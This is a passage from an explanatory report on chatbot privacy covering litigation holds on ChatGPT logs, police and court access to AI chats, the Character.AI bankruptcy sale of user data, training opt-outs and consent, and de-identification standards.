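A second set of allegations involves some 78 million conversations that OpenAI had collected by June 2023 for Project Giraffe, an internal study of how ChatGPT reproduces copyrighted text. The publishers say that OpenAI had already removed personal details from these chats, and that for two years it told them and the court that it had no practical way to search its logs. They learned of the collection when Vincent Monaco testified as OpenAI's chosen representative. OpenAI answered in May 2026 that the publishers had been able to inspect the files since April 2025, on a machine it had set up for them to examine training data. The publishers ask why,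 in that case, OpenAI spent months fighting a request to produce the files.

The collection was already known about by the time of the July motion. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes Judge Wang's March order to hand over the 78 million conversations and another 10 million. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that she put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions. She ordered the two sides to agree on how to de-identify the logs, although the publishers say OpenAI had done this years before. Evidently, de-identifying logs for a company's own researchers does not make them ready to hand to its opponents in court.

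This collection should concern ChatGPT users more than the dispute over who hid it. OpenAI copied tens of millions of conversations for an internal study within about seven months of ChatGPT's launch, and the copies still existed three years later. Deleting the original conversation in 2024 would not necessarily have removed the copy, because OpenAI exempts de-identified text from its 30-day deletion limit.

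A footnote in the brief helps explain the 30 days. OpenAI says its support staff can't recover a deleted chat, but at a hearing in May 2026 its lawyers described a 30-day preservation period for material marked for deletion, "so that we can go back". Both statements can be true if engineers can recover chats that support staff can't. In that case, the 30 days are partly a deliberate safety margin and not just the time that erasure takes.

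The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million, to find that the logs would have shown systematic copying, to instruct the jury accordingly, and to award them costs. The Times has spent a total of more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026).

OpenAI filed its opposition to the news outlets' sanctions motion in mid-August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) quotes the company as accusing the publishers of an "end run around proving their case". According to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), OpenAI says the motion misrepresents routine discovery practices as violations.

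The motion still appears to be pending. OpenAI's chronology of the case includes court orders from August and October 2026 but no ruling on sanctions, though OpenAI, as a party to the case, may have omitted unfavorable rulings. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November that the judge had not yet ruled on fair use, the main question in the case.

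### Did users lose anything they had been promised?

One argument is that the hold took nothing from users because the terms they accepted had always allowed for it. Belanger reported that Stein made the central point in June 2025, when he suggested that OpenAI's user agreement already permitted it to retain data for a legal process. The argument has four premises, some stronger than others.

1. **Users agreed to the exception.** Account holders did, at least in the sense that they clicked past it. But people who use a diet app built on OpenAI's API may never have seen OpenAI's terms, and neither has the friend whose illness somebody describes in a chat. OpenAI raised a version of this objection, saying that its API customers rely on its retention policies when they make promises to their own customers. Wang acknowledged that OpenAI might have contractual obligations to its users and left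 the order in place.

2. **The order was a legal requirement of the kind the exception describes.** OpenAI disputed this, in effect, by arguing that the order was itself contrary to law. A court, it said, needs a substantial basis for thinking that preservation will serve a useful purpose, and must weigh the burden. Wang replied that relevance and proportionality were still open questions, and that she would keep the data safe while the parties argued about them. After Stein refused to intervene, OpenAI had to obey. The premise is true, but it would be equally true of any order that survived an appeal, however broad.

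3. **Locked storage does no harm.** OpenAI said that people confide in ChatGPT because they know they can delete what they wrote, so the hold damaged that trust even if nobody read a word. Wang was unmoved by the most alarming form of this complaint. When a user named Aidan Hunt tried to join the case and compared the order to mass surveillance, she answered that an order to retain documents for a lawsuit was nothing of the kind. So far she seems to have been right. The publishers' 20 million conversations came from chats that OpenAI had kept in the normal way, and in October 2025 the company said it was not handing the April to September data to anyone. But a stored copy is something that a thief can steal or another litigant can demand.

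4. **People who hand their words to a company have little privacy left to lose.** OpenAI compared its users to the targets of wiretaps, citing a case about secretly recorded telephone calls. Stein found the comparison misplaced in his January 2026 ruling. ChatGPT's users had given their text to OpenAI voluntarily, he reasoned, and OpenAI kept it in the normal course of business, so their privacy interest was weaker. He didn't say that they had none, and he relied on the safeguards in upholding the order. His reasoning also fits deleted chats less well, because the normal course of business for those was to destroy them.

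The first two premises are enough to show that OpenAI probably broke no promise to its account holders, but users could still have lost something. A user who deleted a chat in June 2025 had good reason to expect it to be gone by August, but OpenAI probably still had it in October unless the user lived in Europe.

### What police can get

US law on police access to stored messages comes mostly from the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote with email and rented computer storage in mind. The Act sets three levels of legal process, and police must meet stricter requirements to get more sensitive data.

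| What the police want | What they usually need |
|---|---|
| Basic account details, such as name, payment method and connection times | A subpoena, which often doesn't require a judge's approval |
| Other records about the account that don't reveal what the user wrote | A court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant |
| The conversations themselves | A search warrant, for which a judge must find probable cause |

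It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots, since the provider is a party to the exchange and doesn't just carry it. Even so, the large providers ask for a warrant before they release conversations. They can also disclose data voluntarily in an emergency that threatens someone's life. A provider may also refer a user to the police without a warrant after its monitoring flags a chat.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to produce data they control in response to a legal demand, even if they store it abroad. A court can also forbid a provider to tell the user about a demand, so not receiving a notice is only weak evidence that no demand was made.

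In October 2025, Thomas Brewster reported in Forbes on what seems to have been the first publicly known federal warrant for ChatGPT data. Investigators were looking for the administrator of a child abuse website. While talking to an undercover agent, the suspect mentioned using ChatGPT and repeated some prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from Star Trek. The agents then asked OpenAI for information about the person who had typed them.

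Investigators normally use a warrant to get the contents of a named account. They used this warrant to find out who had written a particular prompt, which is possible only because the provider can connect stored text to accounts. Although the method looks harmless when the prompt is as odd as Sherlock Holmes in space, it could also be used to identify everyone who had asked about abortion pills in a particular week, including a great many people who had done nothing unlawful.

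Providers publish transparency reports that count government demands. Brewster reported that OpenAI received 71 requests in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information from 132 accounts. Those numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, although police interest has probably grown since. Google's report combines requests across its services, so it doesn't show how many concerned Gemini. Companies may disclose the number of national security demands only in broad ranges.

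These reports also leave out civil lawsuits, because they count only government requests. A user who judged the risk of disclosure from the transparency report alone would miss by far the largest known case, the 20 million conversations that OpenAI delivered to the publishers. Those conversations had no names attached, and names are usually what police want most.

Police often don't need the provider's help to read a user's conversations. If they seize a phone or laptop that is logged in, they may find the whole conversation history on it, along with any replies the user saved as documents.

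### Is a chat with a bot privileged?

Prosecutors got the documents in roughly this way in *United States v. Heppner*, the leading American ruling on whether chats with an AI are confidential in court. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, knew that he was the target of a fraud investigation and had already hired lawyers. On his own initiative, he used Claude to work through the facts and his possible defences, and later sent the resulting documents to his lawyers. Agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. His lawyers asked the court to keep them from the prosecution.

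They relied on two protections. *Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of getting legal advice. *Work product* covers material that a party or its representatives prepare because of a lawsuit, and is meant to keep one side from reading the other's thinking.

In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan rejected Heppner's claims of attorney-client privilege and work product protection. Privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and has no lawyer's duties to its users. The exchange was also not confidential, because Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected what they typed, could train on it, and could disclose it to third parties, including the authorities. Heppner had not used Claude on his lawyers' instructions, and sending them the documents afterwards could not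 make the documents privileged. The work product claim failed because the lawyers had neither prepared the material nor asked for it. Rakoff left open a different result if a lawyer directs the client to use the chatbot, since it might then resemble an accountant or translator whom the lawyer brings in to help.

Rakoff also cited Stein's January ruling in the copyright case to support the view that AI users have no substantial privacy interest in what they voluntarily tell the service. This overstates Stein's ruling, which found one privacy interest weaker than another. The chats in that dispute were de-identified and a protective order was in place. Heppner's documents, by contrast, had his name on them, and the prosecutors wanted to use them against him.

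A court in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion that same month. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman suing her former employer without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and the employer demanded the records. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti denied the demand. He treated her use of ChatGPT as work product and held that typing into it didn't give up the protection. He reasoned that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person, and that a party loses the protection by letting an opponent see the material or by making that likely.

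The rulings differ partly because the facts do. Warner was acting as her own lawyer, so her preparation was the legal preparation in the case, while Heppner had lawyers and was working without their direction. But the judges also disagreed about the provider's involvement. Rakoff found that disclosure to Anthropic destroyed confidentiality, while Patti saw no disclosure that mattered. Neither ruling binds other courts. For now, someone who has a lawyer should assume that prosecutors can read whatever she tells a consumer chatbot about her case. A business plan with stricter confidentiality terms would weaken only one of Rakoff's reasons.

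In June 2025, during the dispute over the preservation order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an "AI privilege" and said that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Federal courts could in principle create such a privilege, because Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets them develop privileges case by case. Congress could also create one by statute.

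Altman's best precedent is *Jaffee v. Redmond*, in which the Supreme Court recognised a psychotherapy privilege in 1996. The Court reasoned that patients won't speak frankly if a court can later hear what they said. It also reasoned that much of the evidence would never exist without the privilege, so the justice system loses little by protecting it. Supporters of a similar privilege for chatbots could add that many people type their legal and medical troubles into a chatbot because they can't afford a professional, and that current law gives more secrecy to those who can.

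People already speak frankly to chatbots without any privilege, which undercuts the main argument in *Jaffee*. Therapists and lawyers also accept duties in return for privilege. They need licences, which they can lose for betraying a confidence, and they don't use what clients say to develop products. A blanket privilege would cover conversations about homework or fraud as well as personal disclosures. It could also protect the provider, since families who sue over a chatbot's part in a death need the conversations as evidence. The law could limit that problem by giving the privilege to the user rather than the company, so that the user or the user's heirs could waive it.

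A narrower rule seems easier to defend. It would cover conversations in which someone seeks legal, medical or psychological help, on services that bind themselves not to train on those conversations or let staff browse them. Even this rule would only govern what a court may hear. The provider would still hold the text, and anyone who bought the provider could hold it too.

### When someone buys the company

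Most privacy policies let the company transfer users' data in a merger, sale or bankruptcy. Users of Character.AI, a service on which people hold long conversations with invented characters, faced this possibility when the company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Futurism reported the announcement in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The company had once been worth more than a billion dollars and had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used the service.

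A bankrupt company has to raise money for its creditors, and a record of what millions of people said to their AI companions may be among the most valuable things it owns. American bankruptcy law places only limited restrictions on selling it. Under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, if the company's privacy policy forbade sharing personal information with outsiders, the company can sell that information only in a way that fits the policy, or with the court's approval after an independent privacy ombudsman has had a chance to report. If the policy allowed transfers in a sale, the restriction has little effect.

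The Code also defines personal information narrowly. The definition includes names, postal and email addresses, telephone numbers and payment card numbers. Other information counts only when it is linked to one of these and would help someone identify or contact the person. A buyer who wanted the chats as training data could ask for them without the account details and argue that the section didn't apply. But the chats might still identify a user who had mentioned her job, her town and her divorce.

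Forty-two attorneys general objected to Character.AI's sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). State officials had raised similar objections in 2025, when the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt while holding the DNA data of about 15 million customers. A non-profit led by 23andMe's founder bought most of the business for $305 million and promised to honour the existing privacy policy, including customers' right to delete their data.

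Character.AI held its auction anyway. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that a buyer won the platform in early December with a bid of over $32 million. The bankruptcy court still has to approve the bid. The service will keep running, and the buyer will receive adult users' data but not the accounts or data of users under 18.

Excluding the minors' data from the sale is a real concession, given the lawsuits, but it doesn't mean anyone will erase the data. The bankrupt company may have to keep some of the conversations because they are evidence in the lawsuits over the deaths, and that legal hold could outlast the company that promised to delete them. It's also unclear how well the company can identify users who lied about their age when they signed up.

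A company that buys a chatbot service normally takes over the existing terms for adult users, and it will be the one interpreting them. The Federal Trade Commission has long held that a company needs people's express consent before it applies a materially weaker policy to data it has already collected. For new conversations, the buyer can write new terms and treat continued use as acceptance. A user who doesn't want the buyer to have her chats needs to delete them early enough for the deletion period to end before the sale closes.

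## Training on conversations: defaults, opt-outs and consent

A provider can change its terms without changing owners. Until autumn 2025, Anthropic trained Claude on consumers' chats only if they had opted in, except for chats that its safety systems flagged or that users sent as feedback. It now trains on consumers' chats unless they opt out.

Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model, using examples of text, to improve its later answers. A conversation can be one of these examples, and all users then share the adjusted model. A training opt-out is a user's instruction to the provider to leave their chats out of future training, with some exceptions.

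### What the opt-out covers

Suppose the woman with the biopsy report has used a chatbot for a year with the training setting on, and turns the setting off in June. At OpenAI, the change covers her new conversations. Anthropic also promises not to use her earlier chats in future training, but they stay in any training run already under way and in any model it has finished. Providers don't normally announce when a run begins, so she can't know which of her chats she kept out of training.

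Giving feedback can override a user's choice to opt out of training. OpenAI trains on what users share if training is on "or if you provide feedback", so pressing thumbs-down under a bad answer about lymphoma can send the text into training. Anthropic has a wider exception. Its January 2026 policy, according to ConductAtlas, lets it train on feedback and on conversations flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out. Flagged chats are most likely used to improve the filters. Users can avoid the feedback buttons, but they may never learn that a filter flagged them.

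Chatbot companies usually treat uploaded files as part of the conversation. OpenAI's definition of user content includes files, images, recordings and data from connected services, and the company reserves the right to train on all of it. Microsoft, by contrast, excluded the contents of uploaded files from training in May 2025 and promised to blur faces in images, as King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*.

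Whether a coding session can be used for training depends on how the programmer logs in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) applies the training setting to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, when someone uses it through a Free, Pro or Max account, but not when they use it under a business plan or through the API. Two contractors could therefore use the same tool on one client's code with only one of them exposing the code to training, and the client might not know which.

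### Defaults by provider and plan

The table covers individuals' accounts. The entries for Microsoft, Meta and Amazon come from King and colleagues, who read the policies in force in May 2025. Those companies may have changed their terms since.

| Provider | Training on a consumer's chats | How to refuse | What refusing leaves out or costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | On | A switch in the settings | Feedback; chats from before the switch |
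| Anthropic (Claude) | New users choose at sign-up; existing users chose in 2025 | A switch in the settings | Feedback; flagged chats; training already under way |
| Google (Gemini) | On | Turning off saved activity | The user loses her saved history; feedback |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | On, except for users under 18 | A setting | Not stated |
| Meta (Meta AI) | On | No clear route | Does not arise |
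| Amazon (Nova) | Apparently on | None stated | Does not arise |

Business plans mostly start with training off, while individuals have to find that protection themselves. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system. It is also odd that a teenager's account of an eating disorder may have less protection by default than a company's sales forecast, which is less sensitive.

### How Anthropic revised its promise

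Anthropic's earlier policy ruled out training on a consumer's chats unless the user had "explicitly opted in". On 28 August 2025, the company announced a switch to an opt-out model. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) records the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic told users by email and in a pop-up window. It first set the change for 28 September and then moved it to 8 October. After that date, existing users had to either allow or refuse training before they could go on using Claude, and those who refused kept their access.

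Users already had a choice about training, although the company presented the change as giving them one. The change mainly affected people who weren't paying attention. TechCrunch reported that the pop-up had a prominent "Accept" button, with the training switch in smaller type underneath and already turned on. Anyone who pressed the button without turning the switch off agreed to training, and to retention of up to five years instead of 30 days.

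Anthropic handled parts of this well. It told people directly, which many companies don't do, and it didn't apply the new terms to old chats unless the user resumed them. The exception for resumed chats is the weakest part. Suppose a man discussed his divorce with Claude in 2024, under the old promise, and reopened that chat in November 2025 to ask about school fees. With the switch on, the new terms apply to that chat. It is unclear from the announcement whether they cover only his new messages or the earlier ones too, so he would have been safer starting a new chat.

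### What 28 policy documents revealed

King and colleagues at Stanford made the most careful comparison of these terms. They studied Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together have almost 90 per cent of the American chatbot market. They began with each company's main privacy policy and followed its links to anything that covered the chatbot. They also opened new accounts and collected the documents that the sign-up screens and settings pointed to. They found 28 documents in total, including at least six for OpenAI.

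One team member then marked each passage by hand, using a scheme based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second member checked the work. The team didn't use a language model for this because they didn't trust one to be accurate.

The paper found that all six companies it examined appear to train on consumers' chats by default, and that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep at least some chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft described removing identifying details, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training. Google and OpenAI disclosed that people review some chats for training.

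Microsoft excluded users under 18 from training, and Anthropic didn't allow them as users, though it didn't check ages. Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI didn't address the question, and the researchers inferred that they probably treat teenagers' chats like everyone else's. The researchers count these three and Google as companies that appear to train on children's data, so three of the four are included because they stated no policy. They object that children cannot legally consent, which would also apply to Google's opt-in.

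The paper's tables support a more cautious conclusion than its headline. They mark Amazon's training default as "Not Specified" because its written policies didn't mention training and the team relied on a notice in the Nova chat window. The text groups Google with Meta as lacking a clear way to refuse, but the table lists one for Google. Both descriptions are defensible, since Google users can opt out but lose their chat history if they do. The text and tables also disagree about whether OpenAI trains on uploaded files, which OpenAI's current policy settles.

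A policy shows only what a company permits itself to do. When a policy contains the word "may", King and colleagues assume that the company does what is described unless it expressly rules it out. That assumption is sensible for a user deciding what to type, but it is weaker as a finding about what goes into a model, because a company might collect chats for training and then discard most of them as useless. In September 2026, King told ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders don't really know what companies do with the data once it enters training, or what they remove first. She advises people to redact medical files before uploading them and to opt out where they can.

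### Advertising and other uses the switch leaves alone

Even after a user turns off training, OpenAI uses her chats to detect abuse, personalise its replies and study how people use the service. It also uses them for advertising, which would surprise most people. She might reasonably have believed that the company would use them only to answer her.

Using chats for advertising poses a different privacy problem from using them for training. A company can remove the names from a million chats about back pain before training on them, and the model will still give somewhat better answers to everybody. An advertising system has to link the back pain to the person who has it, or at least to that person's device, so de-identifying the chats would defeat the purpose.

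OpenAI shows advertisements to people on its Free and Go plans. In Europe, its policy of August 2026 sets out several arrangements:

- With personalised ads, which need the user's consent, OpenAI draws on past chats, on the ads she has looked at and on information from advertisers, which can include her purchases.
- With generic ads, it uses the current chat, her location, the time of day and the type of device. For this it relies on its legitimate interests and not on consent.
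- She can avoid ads by paying for Plus or Pro, or by taking a free version with tighter limits.

So even the "generic" version depends on what the user is typing at that moment. When it announced advertising in January 2026, OpenAI said that it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics, and that advertisers would not see conversations. Advertisers receive aggregate figures on views and clicks. An advertiser can still learn something about a user who clicks through to its website, because it knows which audience it asked for.

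Meta went further and gave users less choice. In October 2025 it announced that, from 16 December, it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to select the posts and ads they see on its services. Someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups and ads for boots. Users could opt out only by not using the chatbot, though they could adjust their general ad preferences. Meta promised not to use conversations about religion, health, sexual orientation and several other sensitive subjects for ads. At first, it excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the change.

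Such promises can fall short because users can reveal sensitive facts without raising a sensitive subject. In Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations*, King gives the example of a user who asks for low-sugar or heart-friendly recipes. The software might classify her as someone in poor health, and she might begin to see ads for medicines. King adds that the information could end up with an insurer. The ads would require only ordinary ad targeting, but for an insurer to get the information, a company would have to sell or leak the classification. King doesn't cite a case in which a chatbot provider has done so.

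### Did users consent?

To claim that its users agreed to training, a provider has to show that it told them about it, that they understood, and that they could refuse without penalty and change their minds later. Consent is weaker on some of these points than on others, and it varies widely between companies.

Anthropic can best show that it told people, because existing users had to see its pop-up question before they could continue. Other providers make the information available, but most people don't look for it. Grosse and Ebert, in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), surveyed a representative sample of 3,270 British adults in 2024. About a third used a chatbot at least once a week. Most were unaware that companies could train on their data and that they could opt out, although the providers had, in a formal sense, already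 informed them. The survey predates Anthropic's pop-up, and awareness may have risen since.

Users' understanding is harder to establish. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns Toward the Use of General-Purpose LLM Chatbots for Mental Health* (Kwesi et al., 2025) reports interviews with 21 Americans who had turned to general chatbots for emotional support. Some participants believed that the health privacy rules that bind a licensed therapist also protected their chats. An interview study of this size can't show how common the mistake is, but it does show that a person can know that a company runs the chatbot and still be badly wrong about the company's duties.

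More careful reading wouldn't fix this either. A diligent user would have to piece together half a dozen OpenAI documents, and King and colleagues point out that companies usually email customers about big changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary ones. Even then, she wouldn't know how much of her text survives the company's filtering, because that information isn't public.

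ChatGPT and Claude users lose almost nothing by refusing to let their conversations be used for training, but Gemini users have to give up their saved history, and Meta AI users can refuse only by leaving the service. ChatGPT once worked like Gemini, and *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang et al., 2024), an interview study of 19 chatbot users, criticised designs of this kind for discouraging people from protecting themselves. OpenAI has since separated the history and training settings.

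Small design choices also make refusal less likely. The best numbers come from cookie banners. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) ran a field experiment with 40 people and found that removing the refusal button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Anthropic's pop-up had its switch on the first screen, so the comparison isn't exact, but a switch already set to "on" lets users accept without making a decision. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues describe as an attempt to make people feel guilty for refusing. They may be right, but they didn't test the label against a neutral one. The providers could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the share of users who refuse, but they don't seem to do so.

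When a user withdraws consent, Anthropic stops using their old chats in new training, but neither it nor anyone else offers to rebuild a finished model without them. People whose information appears in someone else's chats can't withdraw at all. The husband in the divorce chat and the client whose code went through a contractor's Max account were never shown the opt-out setting.

A person who found the training setting and left it on has probably consented, in the everyday sense, but we can say only that someone who never saw it didn't object. European law makes the same distinction, since a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent under the GDPR. This may be why OpenAI relies on its legitimate interests, rather than consent, as the legal basis for training in Europe. King and colleagues found that every company in their sample that mentioned the GDPR did the same.

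### The case for training on real conversations

Anthropic says in its announcement that it wants to use real chats to help its safety systems recognise harmful requests and flag fewer innocent ones, and to improve later models at coding, analysis and reasoning. Microsoft argues that more varied conversations help Copilot handle regional languages and cultural references.

The safety argument for training on users' conversations has merit. Engineers tend to write tidy test questions, while real people can be vague or angry, or misspell the name of their medicine. A filter trained on more conversations with crime novelists would probably not block one who asks about poisons. Such improvements benefit users, including those who care most about privacy.

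The argument doesn't establish that the default has to be "on". Anthropic built Claude into one of the leading chatbots while using consumer chats only from people who opted in, so chats from everyone else can't be indispensable. Researchers also collected about a million real conversations for WildChat, a dataset published in 2024, by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. King and colleagues want the law to require an opt-in for training.

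A model trained only on volunteers' conversations could serve other users worse, because people who agree to share are probably younger, less worried and less likely to discuss an illness. But the present system has a similar gap, since it mostly leaves out the conversations of businesses such as banks, which still use the improved models. Providers can presumably also manage without the conversations of patients who would rather not take part.

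### The disputed enzyme

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 copies of the model had searched a large DNA database for 21 hours. They flagged a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, because of an unusual repeating pattern beside it. A similar pattern had once led biologists to the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

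Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had been studying the same enzymes for four years. His team called them "jumbotrons" and had published nothing about them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Mestre told the New York Times that the team regularly used Claude for code and manuscripts, had shared unpublished findings with it, and worried that Anthropic had used the information to train later models. He told the Anadolu news agency, in an interview carried in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), that Claude could also access parts of the team's Google Drive and Slack messages. He said the overlap went beyond similar families of proteins to the same genes in the same viruses, but that he couldn't tell whether Claude had drawn on his work.

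Anthropic answered that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. Mestre has stopped using Claude anyway, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

The denial is broader than Anthropic's consumer terms suggest, since by then those terms had allowed training on chats for almost a year. Perhaps the model used in the enzyme search was not trained on chats, or perhaps Anthropic means something narrower by "user transcripts" than a reader would. Either way, users would get a different idea of what happens to their chats from the policy than from the statement.

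Coincidence is a good explanation. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." Anthropic had told the agents to look for interesting reverse transcriptases, and anyone could have found the repeats in the database. Based on public information, the suspicion seems more likely to be wrong than right. But Mestre had no way to check it, and several kinds of evidence could have helped.

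The easiest thing to check is the history of the team's accounts. If the team used a business plan, or a personal plan with training turned off, Anthropic had promised not to train on their chats, except for flagged chats and feedback. The default for personal plans before autumn 2025 also excluded their chats. Ordinarily, Anthropic could have trained only on chats that somebody started or resumed after that default changed, with training turned on. Mestre can look up the settings, but nobody has reported them.

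Anthropic could search its training data for the word "jumbotrons" near the relevant gene names. Finding nothing would be strong evidence in its favour if the search also covered summaries or practice questions that software had derived from chats. A match would show that the chats were in the training data, but not that they caused the discovery. The search would be more convincing if an outside examiner ran it under a duty of confidentiality, because only Anthropic holds the data.

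One could also test the model directly, without internet access. If it connected that nickname with those genes before Mestre spoke publicly, it must have learned the connection from an unpublished source. Failure to connect them would be much weaker evidence that it hadn't, since a model can learn from a hint without being able to repeat it.

The best test would be to repeat the search many times with an older model that Anthropic finished before the team shared its findings. If the older model picked out the same pattern about as often, the chats weren't needed to find it. The full records of the original 950 sessions would also help by showing what the human scientists asked for and how the successful agent reached its result. Logs of staff access could test the claim about the biology team, which concerns people reading chats, not training.

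Mestre proposes three preventive measures: explicit consent in place of unclear defaults, a clear separation between data that a model uses to answer and data that trains it, and controls that let researchers audit which connected services an AI agent can open. The separation would have mattered most to him, because Anthropic could then have answered his question by pointing to a record.

### What regulators have done

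European authorities have mostly asked whether a company had a legal basis for training. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, says legitimate interests can provide one. The company has to identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and show that people's rights don't outweigh it. The board added in its December 2024 opinion that unlawful training can affect whether a company may keep using the resulting model.

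Italy's regulator, the Garante, made the best-known European attempt to penalize unlawful chatbot training. It briefly blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a proper legal basis, had not informed people adequately and had not checked users' ages. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026.

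Other cases have had mixed results. In 2024, after Ireland's regulator took X to court, the company agreed not to train Grok on posts collected from Europeans over about three months. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts, accepting its claim of legitimate interests. But training on public posts is easier for a company to justify than training on private chats, because people who post publicly expect strangers to see what they share, unlike someone describing a miscarriage to a chatbot.

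No general US law requires a legal basis for training, so the Federal Trade Commission has relied on its power to police unfair and deceptive practices. King and colleagues list three companies that the commission ordered to delete both data and the algorithms built with that data. One was Everalbum, a photo storage app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The others were the company formerly known as Weight Watchers, over children's health data, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Losing an algorithm is a harsher penalty than most fines, but a regulator would presumably hesitate before ordering a company to destroy a model that hundreds of millions of people use. As of the study's publication in 2025, the commission had taken no such action against a large chatbot developer.

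The Federal Trade Commission's rule against applying weaker privacy terms to old data without consent goes back to at least 2004, when it acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The company had promised not to share customers' details, then rewrote its policy and rented out details it already held. In February 2024 the commission warned AI companies that quietly and retroactively changing their terms to permit training could be unfair or deceptive.

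Anthropic's change would probably pass that test because it was neither quiet nor, for the most part, retroactive, but its application to resumed chats is doubtful. The man who reopened his divorce chat had written most of it under a promise that Anthropic would not train on it without his explicit agreement. The company's evidence that he later agreed may be that he pressed "Accept" on a pop-up with the training switch already on.

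## De-identified data and what a trained model keeps

Once a chat is used for training, the user's privacy depends on two protections, either of which can fail. The provider may have removed the user's name and account details first, and the trained model should have learned general patterns from the chat without keeping the chat itself.

### What the labels mean

Providers describe the text they keep as pseudonymous, de-identified, aggregated or anonymous. Suppose the woman with the biopsy report typed: "I'm a vet in Aldermere and I've just found out I have lymphoma. How do I tell my partners at the practice?"

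| Label | What happens to her chat | Ways back to her |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous | A code such as "user 48213" replaces her name | Anyone with the key can reverse the code |
| De-identified | The provider removes her name and account link but keeps the words | Her job, town and illness are still in the text |
| Aggregated | Her chat becomes part of a count, such as "412 users asked about lymphoma in March" | Usually none, unless the group is small or someone can compare several counts |
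| Anonymous | Nobody who might get the data could realistically tell that it concerns her | None that matter in practice |

Except for "anonymous", which describes the result, the labels here describe what the company did to the data, whether or not it worked.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted a draft test for anonymity in July 2026, and the public could comment on it until 30 October, as Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a company can safely treat data as anonymous if it meets three conditions:

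- No record contains a unique combination of details about one person.
- Nobody can link a record to other data about the same person.
- Nobody can use the data to infer something specific and meaningful about a person in it.

Data that fails a condition may still count as anonymous, but the company has to show that the likelihood of identification is insignificant. Aggregates can fail too. In one of the EDPB's examples, one report says that a firm's six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and another says that the five on the product team earn €480,000 in total, so anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

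Data can also be anonymous for one company and personal for another. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* describes the court case behind this principle. An EU agency gave Deloitte pseudonymised comments from a failed bank's shareholders, and the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that such comments might not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of finding out who wrote them.

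The board tells companies not to call data "de-identified" if the people in it are still identifiable. That could be a problem for several chatbot providers, which use the word for text they keep for years.

### How three ordinary facts single out one person

If the invented town of Aldermere has 9,000 residents, six of them vets, and one person in 500 has lymphoma, then about 18 residents have the illness. Thousands of people elsewhere share the woman's job. But she is one of only six vets in the town, and the chance that any of the other five also has lymphoma is only about 1 per cent, so her town, job and illness together almost certainly describe one person.

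Even with her name removed from the chat, a stranger could use the local practices' websites to narrow the candidates to six, and a colleague who had noticed her hospital appointments could identify her.

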